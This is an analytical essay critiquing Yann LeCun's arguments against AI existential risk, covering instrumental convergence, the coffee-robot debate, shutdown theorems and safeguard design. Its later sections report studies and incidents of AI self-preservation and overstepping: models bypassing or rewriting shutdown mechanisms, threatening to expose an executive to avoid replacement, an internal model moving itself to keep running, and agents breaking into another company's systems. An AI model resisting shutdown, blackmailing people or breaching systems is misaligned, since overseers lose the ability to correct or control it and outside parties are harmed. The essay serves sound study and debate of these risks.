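# Written critiques of Yann LeCun's arguments against AI existential risk

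## What LeCun argued, and how he and his critics came to disagree

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped found deep learning, the technique behind almost all current AI, in which large neural networks are trained on data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 the three disagreed publicly about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Hinton and Bengio came to think that advanced AI poses such a risk, perhaps soon. LeCun thinks the risk is negligible and has defended that view in essays, interviews and social media posts.

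Hinton taught LeCun, and the two have been friends for decades. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics (Wright, 2026, *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*). Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and was warning of the danger by 2015. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* made Bengio more aware of it.

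Much of the dispute depends on the difference between dominance drives and instrumental goals. LeCun's best-known argument concerns dominance drives, while his critics mostly worry about instrumental goals. A dominance drive is a built-in motive to rule others for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a robot sent for coffee has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't fetch anything once it is off. Every AI system of the kind at issue has an objective, the measure of success that people build or train it to pursue. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, including self-preservation and control over resources.

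### The four premises

LeCun's case comes down to four premises, which he has stated in different places.

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. LeCun made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador that Scientific American published on 26 September 2019. Animals have survival instincts, they wrote, because natural selection put them there, and among primates intelligence became a tool for winning rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Intelligence by itself "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Their evidence was zoological: orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies.

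2. Designers would build in safeguards and correct mistakes as they appear. A safeguard, or "guardrail" in LeCun's usual word, is a part of an AI's objective or design meant to rule out harmful actions. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he told reporters in Paris on 13 June 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he proposed to hard-wire objectives so that a system cannot produce an output that breaks them, and he compared the choice of guardrails to writing laws for people. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, he said, and AI would too. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

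3. Defensive AIs and open release would contain bad systems. The defensive half is the idea that people with well-behaved AIs would use them to stop badly behaved ones. Open release means publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that open models had been around for years without massive misuse, and that the benefits were "so overwhelming, you might want to live with those risks".

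4. Human-level AI has no known design yet, so the discussion is premature. "We don't even have a good design for a superintelligent AI system yet," LeCun said in the TIME interview, a superintelligent AI being one that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In Paris he compared the worriers to someone asking in 1930, before the turbojet existed, how engineers would make turbojets safe.

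If no AI would ever seek control over people, LeCun hardly needs his other premises. But his argument from evolution covers only motives that evolution produces. An AI with no drive to dominate might still seek control as a means to some other goal, and then his case would depend entirely on the safeguards and defences. His case for open release also depends on the other premises, as he partly admitted to TIME when he said that for people who believe the risks are existential "the trade-off is not a trade-off".

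The fourth premise, if true, means the danger is further away, but it doesn't rule the danger out. It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's confidence in safeguards, because nobody can be sure that safeguards will work on a machine that nobody yet knows how to design. LeCun would answer that his critics can't be sure such a machine will fail either. That is fair, but it justifies only uncertainty, and LeCun's claims go well beyond uncertainty.

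### From precaution to "zero concerns"

The two sides once disagreed less. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, objected to press reports that contrasted worried celebrities with unworried scientists. He listed prominent researchers who took the risk seriously, beginning with Russell. He also argued that both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and that neither wanted panic or a ban on research. His strongest example was LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic. Even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, LeCun had said, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". Alexander thought the two sides still disagreed about when to start preparing, and about whether AI might advance so suddenly that preparation would come too late.

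The 2019 article explained why LeCun's side thought the danger was unreal, and it drew Russell and Bengio into a Facebook exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The debate grew sharper after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a post on 2 April 2023, quoted by the New Statesman (2023), LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". On 14 April he wrote that AI was still "missing something big" that babies and animals have, an understanding of how the world works. By June he was blaming a "destructive moral panic". He also said that Hinton had been thinking about these matters for only a couple of months. This was not quite right, because Hinton had told the New Yorker in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton changed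 his timeline in 2023, when he gave up his 2015 forecast that no machine would match the brain before 2070.

On 19 November 2025 LeCun announced on Facebook that he was leaving Meta after 12 years and creating a startup, as Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025) reports. AMI Labs lists him among its founders on its website, where it promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", so the second premise is now the company's research programme.

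LeCun's 2026 statements follow the same structure as his earlier ones. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal Daedalus, he had "no question" that machines would one day equal humans in every domain, but he thought that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" had to come first. Even when AI systems are better researchers than people, he added, "we will still be their boss". In May he told Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that talk of extinction was "extremely destructive" and was depressing some high school students. He advised readers to ignore AI companies' chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. LeCun has interests too, as executive chairman of a company built on a rival approach. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said that there is "simply not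 a path to human-level intelligence" through large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*).

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, on their own. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published on 1 October, that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the sealed test environments, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". This explanation is consistent with the first premise but weakens the second. If LeCun is right, the agents had no wish to dominate, but they still attacked an outside company because competent, well-funded designers had failed to build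 a safeguard that he regards as easy.

Eleven days later in Seoul, he opposed calls to slow AI development. Park (박, 2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he called AI taking over the world science fiction. He argued that no all-powerful system will appear overnight, because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He also said that current AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. In May he had told Axios, without making that exception, that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". The exception matters for the fourth premise because people make better AI by developing software.

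### Does ChatGPT understand what it says?

LeCun told TIME that he disagrees with Hinton for two reasons. The first is that Hinton rates language models more highly than LeCun does and expects them to contribute more to reaching human-level AI. The second is that Hinton assumes a more intelligent entity will want to take over, which LeCun called "just wrong".

In mid-2023 Harry Lambert of the New Statesman asked Hinton for the strongest argument against his own position. Hinton replied that LeCun thought the worry was rubbish, and that it all came down to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. Hinton thinks it does. He sees understanding as a system updating what it knows, not as a "magic internal essence". He rejected the view, which he attributed to LeCun, that a system must act on the physical world to understand it. "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists," he said, since they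 can't act on black holes. He still held his position in 2026, when he told the Big Technology podcast that today's systems already understand people.

LeCun's argument is subtler than the retort suggests. *AI and the limits of language*, an essay by Browning and LeCun first published in Noema in 2022, argues that the problem is language itself, because most of what humans know and all of what animals know is never put into words. A system trained only on text is therefore "doomed to a shallow understanding" (quoted in The Decoder). On this account, the problem is the limited data these systems learn from, and their lack of hands is only part of it.

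In the 2026 conversation with Manyika, LeCun described what he thinks is the missing component, a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that follows. A system with a world model can plan by setting a desired end state and searching for a sequence of actions that leads there. LeCun then granted Hinton's point almost word for word, saying that astronomers cannot influence what they observe but still arrive at models that are "kind of causal". Hinton had himself told Lambert that a person's understanding of objects "changes a lot" when they handle them. Their remaining disagreement is over an empirical question, whether training on text, or on text and images, yields a world model good enough for planning.

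Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?*, thought that Hinton had undercut himself, because highly dangerous AI would be no harder to imagine if human minds did differ in kind from AI systems. Cowen is right about this. A machine that plans well can do harm whether or not philosophers would call its inner workings understanding. If language models do understand the world, human-level AI may be near, which would put LeCun's fourth premise in doubt but leave his other three unaffected. Hinton's own reason for expecting a takeover was instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a theory of understanding. He told Lambert that AIs will seek more control in order to achieve the goals people set them.

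### Psychology and unfamiliarity

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio asked how rational colleagues with shared humanist values could disagree so strongly, and looked for the cause in the researchers themselves. He drew mainly on his own experience. He had read Russell's book before it was published and followed its argument, but went on "looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within months he had cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He wrote that accepting the danger was painful because people want to see their life's work as good, and that this wish makes reassuring arguments attractive. In June 2023, he had told the New Statesman that he once made LeCun's arguments himself.

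To his credit, Bengio applied the warning about bias to both sides and to himself. That also limits what his essay can prove, because a motive for believing something is no evidence that it is false. LeCun has offered psychological explanations for his opponents' views. In 2023 he wrote that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but had a superiority complex, as VentureBeat reported. In 2026 he told Forlini that adherents of effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, suffered from "paranoia". He has acknowledged his own bias at least once, telling TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

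Bengio's essay is more convincing when it turns from psychology to a historical example. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought it conservative to play the possibility down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Two people can agree on the odds and still disagree about what caution requires. This may have been true of LeCun and Bengio in 2015, but they now disagree about the odds as well.

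*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some survey evidence on the views of researchers in general. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Respondents rated nine statements, several of them close to LeCun's premises, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

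| Statement | Nearest premise | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 1 | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 1 (denies it) | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2 | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
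| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 4 | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | the conclusion | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found that the answers clustered loosely into two outlooks, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have believed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should worry about them, much as LeCun did in 2015.

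Field's preferred explanation for the disagreement is unfamiliarity. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or better. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Those who knew the idea better were less inclined to say that people can always turn a bad AI off (a correlation of −0.30) or that the risks are overstated (−0.23). These correlations account for 9% and 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had each participant read one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Russell and a control article that avoided the subject, and found no significant change of opinion afterwards. Because the survey had a 10% response rate and so few safety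 researchers, it is more useful for describing the disagreement than for explaining it.

LeCun had been arguing about instrumental convergence with Russell and Bengio since 2019, so unfamiliarity with the argument can't explain why he rejected it either.

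## Whether an AI would seek control without a drive to dominate

### The argument from evolution

LeCun supports his first premise by comparing animals. In a 2023 social media post, he contrasted orangutans, which he had discussed in his 2019 article, with chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, social species that do have a drive to dominate. He wrote that among people, too, the smartest don't rule the rest and aren't the ones who most want to. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and most of those staff don't want the boss's job. LeCun expects AI systems to be like those staff and humans to remain the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda.

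These examples do show that someone can be intelligent without wanting to dominate. But a lack of ambition is only one reason staff stay subordinate. They also aren't vastly more capable than their employer, they need a salary, and they can go to prison. Even with these constraints, some trusted subordinates have become dictators.

The standard reply to LeCun is that an agent can seek control as a means. People poison the ants in their kitchen because the ants are in the way, without any instinct to dominate them. Bengio makes this argument in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in answer to question 13, which asks why AIs would have survival and domination instincts when people could program them as tools. He adds two dangers that don't depend on instrumental convergence. Somebody might program a survival goal on purpose, and a smarter species can wipe out others inadvertently, as humans have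 often done. Bengio likes the idea of AIs that only answer questions, but he calls it an open research problem. He points out that Auto-GPT, a program built around ChatGPT, had already shown how easily people can turn a system that answers questions into one that pursues goals.

Hinton makes the same argument in terms of subgoals, the intermediate steps an AI works out to reach a goal. In his view, the danger comes from competent planning and could arise even if the AI were doing its best to carry out what people asked.

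One of LeCun's online critics argued, without appealing to motives, that any two agents with conflicting goals are already in a contest for dominance, and that whichever gets closer to its goal wins. On this view, humans beat other animals because they are better at predicting the effects of their actions. An AI that predicted better than humans might win by being helpful until people had handed over enough power.

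This assumes the conflict will arise, and LeCun would say that sensible designers will prevent it. A reader of the critic's argument made a better objection. If people could define dominance precisely and make avoiding it an AI's overriding motive, the AI couldn't seek control "for other reasons", because no other reason would be strong enough. The critic answered that dominance is a result of behaviour, not its cause, but this doesn't answer the objection, because designers can rule out results too. However, the objection requires someone to build in a motive against dominating that is stronger than all the AI's other motives, which is much more than leaving out a drive to dominate. That is LeCun's second premise, and the argument from evolution doesn't support it.

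### The coffee robot

The best-known exchange on this point was in September 2019, in the comments under LeCun's Facebook link to his Scientific American article. One commenter complained that LeCun had never directly addressed instrumental goals. Russell then described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. He modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions with uncertain results and tries to maximize its reward. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

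Russell gave no numbers, but a simple example shows what his conclusion depends on. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot. If the robot leaves the human alone, the human switches it off with probability *p*, so the expected value is 1 − *p*. If it tries to disable the human, people retaliate and stop it with probability *q*. Its designers may also have attached a penalty *c* to harming a human, which applies whether or not the attempt works. The expected value of trying to disable the human is then 1 − *q* − *c*, which makes it the better choice when *q* + *c* < *p*.

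With *p* = 0.01, a 1% chance that the human switches the robot off, the cases come out as follows.

| Case | *q* | *c* | Value of leaving the human alone | Value of disabling the human | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |
| Retaliation likely enough to matter | 0.05 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leave alone |
| Penalty for harm | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |
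| Retaliation, but a more capable robot | 0.005 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Disable |

Russell was right about the robot he described, which faces neither retaliation nor a penalty. Zador questioned whether disabling the human is the best solution, arguing that killing humans is risky because they retaliate and might also build robots to protect themselves. This is a good objection when *q* is 0.05, but *q* depends on how capable the robot is compared with the people trying to stop it. A robot that plans better or hides its intentions better has a lower *q*, and at 0.005 attacking is again the better choice. Retaliation therefore deters weak machines but not the very strong ones that the argument about existential risk concerns.

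Zador also said that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The forcefield also harms no human, so the robot would incur no penalty for it in the illustration.

LeCun's main objection was that simple penalty terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour, and he compared Russell's worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people. If the penalty *c* is 0.02, the robot leaves the human alone even when it could win without risk. This explains how LeCun could accept Russell's mathematics and still think it relevant only in "a fantasy world", where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them no safeguards. However, the right penalty depends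 on the situation. If the chance of being switched off rises to 10%, a penalty of 0.02 is too small, and the robot attacks. Choosing penalties that work in situations nobody foresaw is a hard engineering problem, but LeCun is right that it is a different problem from the one his article discussed.

LeCun also replied that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so people can turn it off then. This is true of a robot with one errand, but many of the jobs that people want AI to do have no such end point. The commenter who started the exchange had given the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would dominate each other. In the illustration, disabling the human gains the robot *p* − *q* − *c*, which is at most a hundredth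 of a coffee when *p* is 0.01 but could be half a coffee when *p* is 0.5. So the strength of an instrumental goal depends on what is at stake, and orangutans may have little to gain from ruling each other.

Late in the exchange, LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with the example of climate change. He argued that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, yet by pursuing profit they had outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. Bengio, who had asked LeCun to respond to Russell, concluded that the debate depended on whether people can handle misaligned objectives. He suspected that LeCun and Zador, unlike Russell, were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success.

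In *Human Compatible*, published the same autumn, Russell used the coffee robot to argue for machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Such a robot has a reason to accept shutdown, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the robot is about to do something bad. This reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain that it knows what people want. So Russell and LeCun agreed that people shouldn't build the dangerous robot, but Russell thought that the field's standard method, optimising a fixed objective, was a way of building it.

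### What the theorems show

Alex Turner was trying to prove instrumental convergence mathematically when the Facebook debate began, and he later judged that both sides had been confused. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but he also thought LeCun's article had raised the good question of why an AI's objective must reward seeking power if people choose that objective. But nobody in the debate had said what they were estimating. Turner thought they should have fixed an environment, stated their beliefs about what objective the AI might have, and then argued about how likely seeking power was to be the best policy, or to result from training.

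This complaint is fair, because Russell had proved his point for only one environment, which he had designed for the purpose. Zador was making a claim about probability when he said that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy were "close to a set of measure 0", but he never said what the probabilities were.

In 2021 Turner and colleagues published theorems showing that in many Markov decision processes, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible objectives. Suppose a robot can either switch off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one it values most, staying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. This supports instrumental convergence as a claim about objectives in general. But engineers don't choose objectives at random, and the theorems apply to perfect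 planners, whereas trained systems plan imperfectly.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to make the mathematics fit trained systems more closely. They assumed that training determines how an agent behaves in situations it has already met, and that every objective consistent with that behaviour is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the agent will very probably avoid shutdown in some new situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, because AI systems apply what they have learned to new cases. An AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included nothing about albino snakes.

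Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who proved from six assumptions that an agent will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better by continuing to run. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. Thorstad objects that an AI that cares what people want would take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on may be disastrous, and would also prefer not to disobey. He compares it to his dog, which would rather eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks.

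Thorstad is right that an AI with several goals, including respect for human wishes, might have no overall reason to resist. But his reply works only if people have managed to give the AI that respect, which LeCun's critics doubt. Together, the theorems show that an AI can have a reason to seek control without a drive to dominate. How often real systems will act on such a reason depends on what they learn in training, which has to be studied by experiment.

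### Do current models resist shutdown?

In the most discussed experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

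Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. With the original instructions, the model complied 7% of the time. When the team mentioned the shutdown in the instructions and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the team also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, compliance reached 100% over 1,000 runs, and stayed there when the team told the model that a newer model would replace it. The model also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had submitted its answers, as LeCun had predicted of a robot that has delivered its coffee.

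The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Critics replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is just what instrumental convergence predicts. The results count against a survival instinct, but Russell's robot example doesn't depend on one. The source of the goal matters for safety. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, those instructions can also put shutdown first, but they may not be enough if training has given the model a goal of its own.

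The results of an experiment by Anthropic are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Its researchers gave each model access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Most still did so when the researchers gave them no goal to protect and described a replacement that would pursue the same priorities. The researchers suspected a mix of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and doubt that the setup was real.

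In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models test scores for an AI system in use and a better-scoring replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered 1,000 questions twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. Thirteen models changed their answer to favour the role they had been given more than 40% of the time. The rates ran from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The models' answers as the replacement mostly matched their answers as a neutral judge, so the bias came mainly from their answers as the system facing removal. Letting one model reason at length cut its rate from 77% to 33%. But a model that plays a role well will argue for that role, and Migliarini and colleagues accept that their measure can't reveal motives.

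These two experiments raise a difficulty for LeCun separate from instrumental goals. AI systems never went through natural selection, but language models learn from text written by humans, who did. Researchers at two University of California campuses tested seven recent models from leading developers in situations where obeying an order meant shutting down another AI. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, reports that models defied instructions in order to protect the other system. One explanation the researchers considered, according to Fortune (2026), is that models copy the human instinct to protect others. If so, models could pick up human drives from this text, perhaps including the drive to dominate that LeCun says they can't have, though none of these studies shows such a drive.

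Resistance is much rarer in ordinary work with clear instructions. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of coding tasks and real developers' sessions, and gave the models a way to check that each request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, and a common explanation was that the task came first.

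When Fable 5 had no way of checking, its rate on the second set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Distrust was useful, though, when the researchers hid fake stop requests in the data that models were reading. Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the instructions, and that a model that manipulated people into never asking it to stop would have scored as fully compliant.

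Measured rates of shutdown resistance depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in 1.7% to 8.5% of the *ShutdownMod* tests in which compliance could be checked. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports a higher rate from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), where the model tampered with its shutdown mechanism in 40% of the relevant tests without added guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned that assessment but did not review or revise the findings. One likely reason for the gap is that the model could reach the shutdown mechanism in Concordia's tests, while in the *ShutdownMod* tests the model was only asked to stop.

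Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial settings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

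An internal OpenAI model behaved much like the loyal staff member in LeCun's analogy and still acted to keep itself running. The model, which was working as a research assistant, read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down, according to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report. It considered arranging its own restart but instead saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption, asked for a missing access key and, once it had the key, moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this didn't yet amount to misalignment, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

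## Whether safeguards can be built in and corrected along the way

If an AI can have a reason to seek control without a drive to dominate, LeCun's case depends on his second premise, that designers will build in safeguards and correct their mistakes. He defended this premise most fully in 2019, in the same Facebook exchange as the coffee robot example.

### Brakes, laws and firmware

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but that nobody is stupid enough to build them. He argued that people have shaped the objectives of powerful agents for millennia. They educate children and use laws to restrain adults, companies and governments, and LeCun counts companies and governments as superhuman already. Education and law work from the outside, by giving people reasons not to behave badly,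 whereas engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He therefore expected machines to be much easier to control than people. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting its code.

LeCun didn't claim that designers would get the objective right the first time. He pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He thought he and Russell could agree that nobody can predict every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update an AI's objective when bad effects emerge. He suspected that they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify.

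When another participant asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values, Russell replied: "That's what we are doing, all the time." One of his examples was social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier and dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook's engineers had given the wrong objective to a platform that wasn't very smart but reached billions of people for hours a day. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them.

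Russell and LeCun were both right about Facebook. Competent people had given a powerful system a bad objective, which LeCun had said would take extraordinary stupidity, and then they had removed it. But the software couldn't plan, so it did nothing to protect its objective. The fossil-fuel companies, Russell's other example, did resist, and he said they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier. He had just attended a scientific meeting on ways to control the climate, where the consensus was that even developing a way to manage sunlight was too dangerous because the companies would use it to argue for burning more carbon.

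When Russell first mentioned these companies and called for a change in how people do AI, LeCun answered that such problems belong to law and economics and "have nothing to do with AI per se". But he had offered law as evidence that people can control superhuman entities, so the failures of law are evidence too. He admitted that law occasionally fails with companies and governments, and he called that a more immediate existential threat than AI.

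Russell proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask before acting and to leave alone anything whose value to people is unclear. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 90% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If the robot asks first and the owner vetoes the action when it would do harm, the expected value is 0.9. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 0.79 and asking is worth 0.99. The advantage of asking has fallen from 2 to 0.2, so the robot would act without asking if the delay or inconvenience of asking outweighed that smaller benefit. The robot's caution therefore depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

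A designer could use both LeCun's trainable objective and Russell's uncertain one. With LeCun's, people update the objective after something has gone wrong, while Russell's robot holds back beforehand. LeCun's method is enough if people can still update the objective after the first serious mistake.

### The search for loopholes

LeCun suggested that if an AI is clever enough to foil its designers, they could build an equally powerful AI to set its objective, much as one neural network evaluates another's output in a generative adversarial network. Bengio, whose laboratory invented that technique, replied that such evaluators tend to be biased. If the evaluator stays fixed while the other network trains against it, the other network ends up producing a single kind of output that the evaluator happens to rate highly.

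Five years later, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) developed this worry into a general argument. People give an AI a main goal, *G*, and tell it to respect a safety specification, *S*. Nobody can write down completely what is unacceptable, so *S* is only an approximation, probably in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve *G* without breaking *S* on any reading, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a plan that satisfies both, and that search favours readings of *S* that fit its wording but not its intent. Bengio compares this to a team of lawyers looking for the most profitable course that is still legal.

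The argument explains why a safeguard could pass years of tests and then fail. On easy tasks the AI never needs a loophole, so the gaps in *S* go unnoticed. They start to matter on hard tasks, which are the ones people would most want a superintelligent AI for. If *G* is something to maximise, such as profit, there is always more to gain, so no task is easy in Bengio's sense.

LeCun could reply that legislators patch loopholes all the time and society survives. Bengio answers that legislators get many attempts, while people may not get many against an AI smarter than the best legal team. A more promising reply is that an AI could learn the spirit of the rules. Bengio himself said in 2019 that learned values might hold up better than hard rules in unforeseen cases. But he wrote in 2023 that understanding what people want doesn't guarantee that an AI will do it, so designers would still have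 to make the AI care about the spirit of the rules as well as understand it.

### LeCun's design and Byrnes's critique

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches the kind of AI he thinks people should build. A module called the actor uses the world model to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over time. The cost comes from the intrinsic cost module, which assigns each state of the world a number, high for states the machine should avoid and low for those it should seek. A critic learns to estimate future intrinsic cost, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

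The safety of the design therefore depends on the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggested terms for pain, hunger and curiosity, and social terms that would make the machine enjoy human company and praise, feel good when people nearby are joyful, and dislike their pain. To keep the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour, he wanted this module to be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". This seems to conflict with his insistence in 2019 that people must be able to update objectives. He may have meant that the machine can't change the module while running, but that engineers could still replace it between versions. In that case, a capable machine might have a reason to prevent the replacement.

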